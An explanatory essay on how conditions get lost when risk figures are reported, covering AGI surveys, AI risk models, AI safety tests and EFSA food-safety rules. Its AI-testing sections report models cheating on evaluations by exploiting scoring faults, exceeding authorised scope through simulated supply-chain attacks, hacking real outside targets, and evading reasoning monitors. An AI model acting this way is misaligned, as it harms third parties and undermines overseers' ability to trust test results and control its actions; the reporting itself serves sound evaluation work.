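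It isn't always clear whether a delay has a technical cause. OpenAI shelved its model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI went more slowly than it could if "technically feasible" means only that a company could have trained and released the model, but the limit was technical if the model also had to do as it was told. Halstead thought it plausible that problems with alignment would hold up the Automated Coder, so a reader who subtracts something for safety delays may be counting them twice.

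The project's forecasters considered their conditional forecast more informative than an attempt to account for every possible slowdown. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because it needs to know what would happen if it didn't. But a university planning its computer science courses needs the unconditional forecast.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which received 352 responses. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Respondents were told, "Think feasibility, not adoption," so HLMI can arrive before it is widely used. The timing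 question asked them to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption.

In the third survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives their combined forecast as a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, "if science continues undisrupted".

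AI Impacts collected a fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The date for a 50% chance had moved to 2042, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). In 2016 it was 2061. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and the response rate was about 10%. AI Impacts thought the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. The group has changed its questions little between rounds, so the new date presumably rests on the same assumption about science.

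That assumption excludes a world war or a pandemic that closes laboratories. Whether it excludes a law that limits AI training is less clear, because a respondent might regard such a law as a disruption of science or as an ordinary part of how technology develops. For most readers, though, allowing for the condition would change the forecast only slightly. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a major disruption, and thinks it would lower the chance of HLMI by 2042 to 20%, gets

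0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.47.

The wording of the question has a much larger effect. AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. In the latest survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2098, 56 years after HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. The researchers who ran the survey said it was unclear why the gap was so large. The gap suggests that many respondents do not have settled beliefs about either date, which is a stronger reason to doubt 2042 than the possibility that science might be disrupted.

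### The questions about catastrophe

Some of the surveys' questions about danger assume that HLMI arrives, and others do not. One question begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but that 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome.

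Another question asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" without assuming that HLMI exists, so respondents have to allow for the chance that AI never becomes that capable, and can also count disasters caused by weaker systems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 answers. In the December 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio.

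As with Carlsmith's 5%, readers should not multiply that 10% by the probability that HLMI will arrive. Multiplying is correct for the outcome question, but the result covers only the risk from futures with HLMI. It also makes little difference for someone who expects HLMI eventually, because the question sets no deadline. For example, a respondent who is 95% sure that HLMI will eventually exist, and gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, gets 4.75%.

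*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, whose organizers adapted the second question and added the condition that AI development would be "unimpeded". The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers. The new condition may have raised it by excluding some of the ways society might protect itself. But people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be unusually worried, and this audience answered more than two years after the researchers, so the comparison can't show how much the condition contributed.

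### How reports described the surveys

Press coverage in 2024 usually stated the assumption of undisrupted science, but in the article rather than the headline. VentureBeat's headline gave a 50% chance that AI would beat people at all tasks within 20 years, and only the article included the assumption. TIME (2024) wrote "If science keeps progressing smoothly", which is a little stronger than the original condition, because science can suffer many small setbacks without a major disruption.

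Later accounts report the forecasts with less care. The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* omits both the condition and the 50% probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a research review, repeats the 50% chance by 2047 without the condition, although it discusses how strongly question wording affects answers. Portfolio's article on the new survey also gives 2042 without the condition.

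Portfolio described the catastrophe question more carefully. It stated that the figures cover severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and that they are judgments rather than measured frequencies. This was probably the more useful warning, since many readers would otherwise have taken 10% as the chance that everyone dies.

The supposition that HLMI exists is easier to leave out, because it comes before the question and the answers make sense without it. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, users could bet on whether the median for the extremely bad outcome would exceed 5% in the next survey. The page's title, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, replaces HLMI with AGI and leaves out the supposition, though the full question appears underneath.

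### Separating timing from danger

Conditional questions can reveal disagreements that an overall figure hides. Suppose two researchers each give a 4% chance that AGI will cause a catastrophe this century. One thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The other puts those chances at 8% and 50%.

0.80 × 0.05 = 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.04

They agree on the total risk but disagree about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. If AGI arrived tomorrow and they learned nothing else about its safety, the first would put the risk at 5% and the second at 50%. Evidence of rapid progress should therefore alarm the second researcher far more than the first. Once AGI is close, evidence about whether people can control AI would help settle their main disagreement.

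METR (2025), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, used conditional questions to find out where experts disagree most about what its test results would mean. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict the pace of progress and its effects on society in several hypothetical situations. Two experts who expect different test results can still agree about what would follow from a particular result, and asking only for an overall prediction would not show this agreement.

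Critics of conditional questions doubt that everyone can answer them well. A researcher who considers AGI almost impossible has to imagine that he was badly wrong about AI, then judge how dangerous AGI would be in a world he doesn't understand. His answer counts as much toward a median as that of someone who has thought about such a world for years. This is a fair reason to distrust some of the answers, but asking only for the unconditional probability would hide the problem, because his weak guess would be multiplied by the very small probability he gives to AGI arriving.

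People can also interpret the same condition differently. Respondents told to suppose that HLMI exists "at some point" may picture it arriving in 2030 or in 2130, with very different amounts of time to prepare. Two of them could then give different risk estimates even if they agree on the risk for any given arrival date. Asking about HLMI by a stated year reduces this problem but makes the survey longer.

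The better argument against publishing a conditional figure alone is that readers can't convert it to an unconditional one without knowing how likely the forecasters thought the condition was. The institute published its 80%, so readers can work out that 2050 is not the experts' unconditional median. The AI Futures Project published no probability that development would go as fast as technically feasible, so readers have to supply one. Its forecasters may know no more than their readers about whether governments will intervene, but even a rough figure would show how far the published dates are from the ones the forecasters actually expect.

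## Risk models and safety tests of AI systems

AGI forecasts are about systems that nobody has built yet, but analysts can test AI systems already in use. Each test result holds only for the tasks, instructions and safeguards the testers chose. Two methods published in 2025 are meant to use such evidence to estimate the probability or cost of real harm.

### Reactor methods applied to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from the method that Rasmussen's team used on reactors. The method can't be copied unchanged, because a power plant consists of parts with known failure rates, but nobody can yet break a language model down into such parts. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never thought of.

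An assessor starts with a standard list of system features, covering what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and uses the list to look for hazards. For each hazard, the assessor traces the steps from the feature to harm in society, then chooses one band for the harm's severity and another for its likelihood. Each band spans about a factor of ten because there are too few records to calculate more precise estimates.

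Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that the framework suggests for the likelihood, which is a chain of three steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out convincing telephone fraud. If it can, she gives a 20% chance that criminals will use it for that within a year, and if they do, a 3% chance that victims lose more than $10 million. Multiplying these gives an overall probability of 0.3%. A colleague who assumes the model has the capability, but agrees with her other figures, would get 0.6%. If they report risk in bands, and one band runs from 0.1% to 1%, both would report the same band and their different assumptions would not matter much. But if the first assessor had given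 the capability only a 2% chance, her answer would be 0.012%, a fiftieth of her colleague's.

The formula covers only misuse, so harm that a system causes without being misused would need a separate chain. The total also covers only the risks that somebody assessed. As with the reactor study's list of accidents, a systematic search makes a serious omission less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticize current safety tests for often resting on unwritten assumptions. Under their framework, assessors document the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A software tool then combines the estimates into a "risk report card", and separate documents explain the reasoning behind the estimates. Decision makers are supposed to consider the card and the documents together. If someone forwards only the card, its readers miss the reasoning, much as people who read only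 the reactor study's summary missed its conditions.

### From test scores to damage

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks, note that AI companies set safety thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting harm. Their method is meant to support claims about harm, for example that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, the expected damage will probably exceed $1 billion a year.

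The method was developed on cyberattacks. An analyst chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and technique, and breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing each step, and the damage if they succeed. Experts estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, as a baseline. The analyst then picks an indicator, such as a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), and the experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on it.

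The numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | Little or no AI | With a model that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting into a company's network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of reaching valuable data, once inside | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that the company pays, once they have the data | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
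| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $12 million |

In the actual method, experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, then revise their answers after seeing one another's. Because few people know both AI and crime well, the team also tries using language models to make estimates, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. A computer then draws a value for each factor from its range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The results show how often the damage exceeds any given amount.

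The $12 million is conditional on the benchmark score, and this condition is likely to survive in the headline result because the method's typical claim begins with it. The same column also assumes that all 100 groups use the model. If half of them do and the rest carry on as before, there are

50 × 10 × 0.01 + 50 × 20 × 0.03 = 35

successful attacks a year, and the expected damage is $7 million. The estimate also assumes that the AI company's safeguards don't stop the criminals and that their targets don't improve their defenses. An analyst can include each of these as a factor or state it as a condition. A claim that mentions only the score and the damage does neither.

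Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real damage from AI to check such models against. They suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts should review the model. They will need a record of the conditions on which its estimates depend, because if few criminals adopted the AI system, damage could stay flat even though the experts were right about what it does for those who use it.

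### One conversation or a year of use

The fraud and cyberattack estimates covered one year. The same danger would look far smaller if a company reported it per attempt or per conversation.

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that this definition does not specify which event the probability refers to. They compare it with a 40% chance of rain, which might mean that it rained on 40% of similar days, that it will rain for 40% of the day, or that rain will fall on 40% of the area. Under the second reading, it is almost certain to rain at some point. Similarly, an AI system may be very unlikely to cause harm in a single interaction but very likely to cause harm at least once during the year.

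They give no figures for AI, but an invented example shows how much the two can differ. A chatbot has 20,000 users, and each has 500 conversations with it a year, or 10 million in total. Each conversation has a one in a million chance of seriously harming the user.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular conversation causes harm | 0.0001% |
| A particular user suffers harm during the year | 0.05% |
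| At least one user suffers harm during the year | 99.995% |

The last figure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, and the expected number of harmful conversations is ten. This calculation assumes that the harms are independent. Suppose instead that they all come from a faulty update, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cause 1,000 harmful conversations. The average is still ten harmful conversations a year, or one in a million, but the chance of any harm during the year falls from nearly 100% to 1%. To convert the first row into the last, a reader therefore needs to know both the number of conversations and whether the harms are independent.

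Aviation regulators limit failures per flight hour. Murray and colleagues cite an American rule that failures preventing a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 114,155 years of continuous flying. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could still have one such failure about every 33 years.

Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking". The Act leaves companies to carry out many of the assessments themselves, so a company can choose the event that makes its product look safest. It might also report a probability of zero because it has recorded no harm, which gives it a reason to collect little data. If 1,000 conversations produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. For the chatbot above, 0.3% would mean 30,000 harmful conversations a year. Gasiola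 and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would cost a company little once it has the data for one.

### Three time horizons for one model

Testing a model directly avoids some of these difficulties, but the testers still have to decide what counts as success. METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated unusually often. In some tasks, for example, it exploited faults in the test environment to find out what answer the scoring program expected.

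| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose that in ten attempts at long tasks, a model solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the four attempts, leaving three successes out of six.

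Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating suits a different question. An employer who wants software that works should count them as failures. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it stopped cheating might discard them, but this assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others. METR found that discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means, which is weak evidence of its skill at the tasks.

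METR said that it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so its conclusion about the danger doesn't depend on which figure is used. But a writer who quoted either 11 hours or 270 hours from this evaluation without the scoring rule would mislead readers. The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR having noticed the cheating. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, which could change all three figures.

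### Attack rates in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested for more serious misconduct. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether OpenAI's newer model would attack outside targets when asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. A supply-chain attack inserts harmful code into software that other people rely on. Language models simulated the entire setting, so the model's actions did not affect any real system. AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such activity.

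Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. An older model, GPT-5.5, never completed one, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

The rate depended heavily on the instructions. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). Because AISI selected scenarios with high attack rates, the 8% isn't comparable with the 29.2%, and the effect of clearer instructions might be larger or smaller in other scenarios.

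The attack rate also depended on the replies Astra received. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and always got an automated reply to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as a yes. A real supervisor might have refused. AISI's main concern was that the model may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. This could bias the rate in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it believed nothing was real, or behave better if it believed someone was watching.

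Unlike Constantin's headline, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) doesn't mention the simulation in its headline, although the article explains it in the first lines. The headline also refers to the runs with clearer instructions, while the 29.2% in the article comes from the original runs. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the model attacks in 29.2% of cases even when clearly told not to.

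OpenAI ran a different test, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. It is unclear from this sentence whether Astra was also tested without those safeguards. Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and much more dangerous in AISI's. Both results may be correct, because the tasks differed, but neither shows which model is generally more likely to exceed its instructions.

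### From a test rate to a deployment rate

Suppose a company plans to give an AI agent a million tasks a year. Testers report that the agent attacked an outside target in 30% of simulated runs with its safeguards off. Estimating how often it would attack outside targets while doing the company's tasks requires several more probabilities, which are invented for this example.

| Question | Probability | What the test shows about it |
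|---|---|---|
| Does a task resemble the test scenarios? | 0.1% | Nothing |
| If so, does the agent attempt an attack in a real setting? | 10% | 30% in simulation |
| If it does, do the classifiers miss the attempt? | 5% | Nothing, since they were off |
| If they do, do monitoring and access limits fail as well? | 20% | Nothing |

The product is

0.001 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.000001,

or one in a million tasks. The other 99.9% of tasks need a term as well. If the agent attempts an attack in one in 100,000 of those, and the safeguards work equally well, they add 0.999 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.1 in a million. The total is 1.1 successful attacks per million tasks. At a million tasks a year, and treating the tasks as independent, the company has about a 67% chance of at least one.

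A reader who multiplied only the 30% by the classifiers' 5% miss rate would expect a successful attack in 1.5% of tasks, which is more than 13,000 times too high. But the table's total of 1.1 per million tasks depends on its last two rows being right. If the attempts that get past the classifiers are the best disguised ones, monitoring will tend to miss them too. Raising monitoring's failure rate from 20% to 60% would triple the total to 3.3 per million. As with two reactor safety systems that share a generator, the second safeguard's failure rate must be its rate when the first has already failed.

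The first row may be the most uncertain in practice. A software firm that uses the agent to test its own security could have such tasks every day, while a law firm might never have one, so the testers can't supply one deployment rate for both.

### The case for testing without safeguards

AISI switched the safeguards off for the test, even if most users will have them on, because it wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. With the classifiers on, a run without an attack could mean that the model never tried or that the classifiers stopped it. Companies also change their safeguards more often than their models. An analyst can combine the model's own rate of attempted attacks with the failure rate of any new set of safeguards, whereas a result for the model and safeguards together would go out of date with every change.

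People sometimes run models with weaker safeguards. In an earlier AISI exercise, models with live internet access took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that AISI had disabled the classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability. Responding to an incident in outside testing, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the safeguards had been reduced "under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". That is a fair reason not to apply the result to customers, but the targets outside the test were real, so the rate without safeguards was the relevant one for them.

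Such results are still useful only to a reader who knows the test conditions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) states in its short abstract that the safeguards were disabled and that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. The two models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. "Completed" is also a condition, since it leaves out runs that ended early.

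Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many other conditions. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, some standard defenses were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions would all tend to make the result overstate the danger to a well-run company. But AISI thought a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports an official's view that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The result could therefore overstate or understate the danger to an ordinary company.

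### The risk rating in a system card

AI companies usually describe such tests in a *system card*, a document published with a new model. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement.

These ratings measure capability. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical based on what the model had done against well-protected software. It separately described the safeguards needed against criminals who might use the model and against the model acting without authorization. In the three-factor formula, the rating puts the first factor close to 1 and gives no value for the other two. Critical therefore doesn't mean that serious harm is likely, and a reader can't compare it with a reactor's chance of a core melt.

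OpenAI released the model because it considered the safeguards sufficient. In the model's card, OpenAI calls them its strongest yet, which compares them with earlier safeguards but doesn't show how often they fail. OpenAI's case for release also depends on assumptions about how the model behaves outside tests. The card's opening summary reports evidence against several of these assumptions.

| Ground for confidence | Assumption needed for ordinary use | Evidence in the card's summary |
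|---|---|---|
| Results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests | The model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | More signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing tests |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Bad intentions are visible in that reasoning | Better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests |
| Refusal of high-risk requests | Users can't trick the model into complying | Weaker resistance to such tricks, after which OpenAI adjusted the refusals |

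This is much better than the Reactor Safety Study's summary, which omitted its most uncertain assumption. But the card reports these findings separately, so readers have to work out which of the other results these findings weaken.

The same problem affects a comparison in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra misbehaved half as often only if the monitor caught the same share of each model's misbehavior. If both models misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 cases from Sol and 40 from Astra, Astra would still receive half as many flags. OpenAI notes in the card that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show. Testers could also check the monitor by planting known cases of misbehavior in each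 model's records and reporting the share it catches.

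## Food safety reporting rules and experiments on readers

Readers of a system card have to work out for themselves which findings weaken which others. By contrast, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food and animal feed, adopted rules in 2018 that require its authors to tell readers which uncertainties a figure includes and what they assumed about the rest.

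### Quantify together, then describe the rest

*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure. Assessors list the sources of uncertainty in each part of their work, such as sparse data or a doubtful extrapolation from animals to people. They don't need a number for each source, but they try to express the combined effect of as many as possible as a probability or a range of probabilities, using data, calculation or expert judgment.

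In one of the guidance's examples, assessors want to know how much of a substance someone takes in each day. They think there is less than a 10% chance that the food contains more than 10 milligrams of the substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that the person eats more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. The daily intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams only if at least one of these amounts exceeds its limit, so the chance of an intake above 2 milligrams is below 10% + 5% = 15%.

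This bound holds whether or not the two uncertainties are related, so the assessors don't need an assumption like the one Rasmussen's team made about common causes. Assuming independence would lower the bound only slightly, to 14.5%.

Assessors can't quantify some uncertainties, even roughly. For each of these, they have to report which part of the assessment it affects and how, what causes it, why they could not quantify it, what they assumed about it, and what might reduce it. If they don't choose an assumption, they are usually assuming that the uncertainty has no effect. Benford and colleagues therefore call the resulting figure "conditional on whatever assumptions have been made about those unquantified uncertainties".

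*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), a longer companion document, adds that assessors should make clear that the likelihood of other conditions is unknown. In the notation used for the dam, assessors publish P(X|A) and state that they can supply neither P(A) nor P(X|not A). The document also advises them to consider whether such a conclusion is worth offering as advice or whether they should call the assessment inconclusive. A conditional conclusion seems most useful when its recipients can check the condition or control it, for example by enforcing a rule.

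Assessors don't have to list conditions that apply to all science, such as the limits of current knowledge and the possibility of something nobody has thought of. These are part of what Aven calls background knowledge, and repeating them in every report would make the case-specific conditions harder to find.

### The ban on hints

Assessors may not describe an unquantified uncertainty as negligible, minor, large, likely or unlikely. Benford and colleagues reason that anyone who can honestly use such a word has some idea of the size of the effect and should revise the probability to include it.

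Suppose the engineers at the dam write that their 1.8% assumes working spillway gates, and that the gates are "unlikely" to jam. Under EFSA's rule they would have to give a number or drop the word. They settle on a 10% chance that the gates jam when needed, and a 30% chance that the dam then fails:

0.90 × 0.018 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0462

The estimate rises from 1.8% to 4.6%. "Unlikely" fairly described a 10% chance, but it would have led most readers to ignore an assumption that affects the estimate more than everything included in the original figure.

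Some assessors told EFSA that numbers based on judgment would look too precise. The rules let them give a range or a one-sided bound instead. In *Risks for human health related to the presence of grayanotoxins*, on plant toxins in honey, EFSA's experts say only that they are "75% or more certain" that their safety margins would not be lower if particular uncertainties were resolved. A greater danger is that assessors who dislike giving numbers will claim to know nothing, leaving readers without even a vague word such as "unlikely". The rules work only if a rough figure is easier to defend than a claim of ignorance.

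EFSA allows assessors to use words for probabilities they have quantified, and gives each word a fixed range. "Likely" means 66% to 90%, whereas on the IPCC's scale it means 66% or higher.

It also allows conclusions stated without a probability, because some laws require a plain verdict such as "safe". Assessors and officials then have to agree in advance how close to 100% the probability must be for that verdict. Routine assessments of regulated products often follow a fixed procedure with built-in allowances, such as a factor of 100 for differences in sensitivity between animals and people and among people. If the assessors find nothing unusual about the case, they need only name the procedure and report that they checked. The word "safe" doesn't tell a shopper what the verdict depends on, as the procedure's name does for officials who know it.

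### Melamine in biscuits and chocolate

The companion document's example of a well-reported condition comes from 2008, ten years before the rules. That September, thousands of children in China fell ill from milk containing melamine, an industrial chemical that can damage the kidneys. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, which laboratories measure to estimate protein, so adding it can hide that milk has been watered down. The EU already banned Chinese milk, but biscuits and chocolate made with it might have reached European shops. On 19 September the European Commission asked EFSA how dangerous these products could be.

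EFSA (2008) answered five days later with a statement that used a tolerable daily intake (TDI) of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EFSA had no measurements for the milk powder in these products, so for its worst case it used the highest level reported in Chinese infant formula, about 2,500 milligrams per kilogram.

A hypothetical child weighing 20 kilograms would reach the limit with 10 milligrams of melamine, the amount in 4 grams of such powder. If milk powder makes up a fifth of the chocolate and biscuits she eats, she would reach the limit by eating 20 grams of them a day, and three times the limit by eating 60 grams.

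EFSA found that adults would stay below the limit even in the worst case, and so would children who ate average amounts. Children who ate a lot of both biscuits and chocolate could exceed the limit more than threefold. At the end of the summary, EFSA wrote that it was "presently unknown whether such high level exposure scenarios may occur in Europe".

The result for adults is useful without any probability for the scenario. If they stay below the limit with the most contaminated powder, they also stay below it with anything cleaner, provided that 2,500 is about the highest level. The result for children does depend on how probable the scenario is, and the scenario combines heavy eating with contamination. EFSA defined heavy eating as the 95th percentile, so roughly one child in 20 eats that much of a given product, but it had no European data on the contamination. The last sentence describes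 the whole scenario as unknown, so readers can't see that only the contamination was.

The condition reached different readers in different forms.

| Text | Claim about children | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA's statement | Could exceed the TDI more than threefold | "Worst case" nearby, and the unknown likelihood in the summary's last sentence |
| EFSA's press release | Could exceed it "by up to more than three times" | The same, with the unknown likelihood in the last sentence of the main text |
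| FoodNavigator's headline | "Kids could eat three time melamine TDI" | None |
| FoodNavigator's article | Could exceed it three times | "In the worst case" in the first sentence, and a fuller explanation later |
| The Commission's decision | Could potentially exceed it | "Worst case scenario" in the same sentence |

The EFSA press release put its most important qualification where an editor would cut first. FoodNavigator's *Kids could eat three time melamine TDI, warns EFSA* (2008) still included it because the reporter spoke to an EFSA spokeswoman, who called the work "a theoretical exercise" not based on data about such products in Europe.

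The Commission's decision, published on EUR-Lex, called for systematic testing of Chinese products containing at least 15% milk. This was a sensible use of a conditional estimate, because the Commission didn't need to know how likely the contamination was when it could test for it.

### Conditions in later conclusions

EFSA's experts assessed whether gelatine made from the bones of cattle, sheep and goats could spread BSE, or mad cow disease. *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2024) gives a 99% to 100% probability that eating the gelatine would cause no new case in these animals.

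One of their model's results looks very different. If all the bones of one infected sheep went into a small batch of gelatine, and cattle ate it in their feed, at most 7.9% of the model's runs would give fewer than one new case in cattle. Both results can be right because the second assumes that an infected batch exists. The experts considered that very improbable, partly because nobody currently makes gelatine from sheep or goat bones. They also thought that the model overstated the infectivity.

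The reassuring figure therefore depends on current practice, as the experts state in the abstract. They add in the summary that the conclusions need review if practice changes. But the Commission had asked for the assessment because it was considering looser rules, which might make sheep bones worth using. The assessment could thus help to change the practice it assumes, just as a forecast of deaths can frighten people into leaving.

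The abstract also omits a condition that appears in the summary. Nobody currently makes collagen, a related product, from these bones, so the experts could not estimate how much infectivity it would contain. In the summary, they "assumed" that the conclusions for gelatine also hold for collagen, because the processing is similar. The abstract states that the conclusion "is also valid for collagen".

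A condition is harder to lose when it is in the same sentence as the number, because anyone who quotes the full sentence also quotes the condition. In *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, EFSA's experts judge with 90% to 99% certainty that, "when using the Reference Point of 1 mg/kg" of body weight per day, a margin of at least 1,500 between that dose and people's actual exposure would not raise a health concern. However, few newspapers would print such a sentence.

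### Rules for writing to the public

EFSA publishes more than 500 assessments and reports a year but promotes only about a tenth of them, through press releases, videos and similar material. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) covers both the assessments and this publicity. It sorts readers into three levels of expertise and expressions of uncertainty into eight kinds, from a plain conclusion to a full probability distribution, and gives instructions for each. EFSA planned to review the guidance within five years.

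A conditional probability is not one of the eight kinds of expression. A writer would have to treat it as two of them, a probability and a description of a source of uncertainty, and could easily use one without the other. EFSA partly makes up for this in its checklist for applying the guidance, which tells writers to state clearly what outcomes and conditions some kinds of expression refer to. EFSA also tells writers to put a number before the matching word, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because research has found that readers understand this order more consistently.

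The checklist's sample text about carbendazim, a pesticide found on apples, shows how to attach a condition to a range. EFSA's experts simulated the diets of British toddlers and estimated that the amount eaten would exceed the safe level on 10 of every 10,000 days in a toddler's life, with 95% certainty that the true number was between 1 and 40. The text adds that this range covers "only the five sources of uncertainty that were quantified", because a reader would otherwise assume it covered all the uncertainty. Writers must then give the experts' judgment about the other sources.

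### How likely an assumption is to fail

EFSA's rules don't specify which unquantified assumption deserves the most attention. Aven and other risk scientists have a method for deciding this, which they call assessing *assumption deviation risk*. For each assumption, analysts ask how reality might differ from it, how likely that is, how it would change the result, and how much they know about any of this. Berner and Flage sort assumptions in a similar way, by how strongly analysts believe the assumption will fail, how sensitive the result is to it, and how strong the knowledge behind both judgments is.

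Analysts usually give ratings such as low, moderate and high. The table below uses invented numbers to make the reasoning easier to follow. It covers three assumptions behind the 1.8% estimate for the dam. The third column is the average chance that the dam fails if only the assumption in that row is false.

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Chance of dam failure if so | Rise in the estimate | Knowledge |
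|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spillway gates open when needed | 10% | 30% | 2.8 points | Strong: the gates are tested every year |
| Rainfall stays within its past range | 40% | 2.5% | 0.3 points | Weak: climate models disagree |
| The surveyors measured the wall correctly | 0.1% | 5% | 0.003 points | Strong: two surveys agree |

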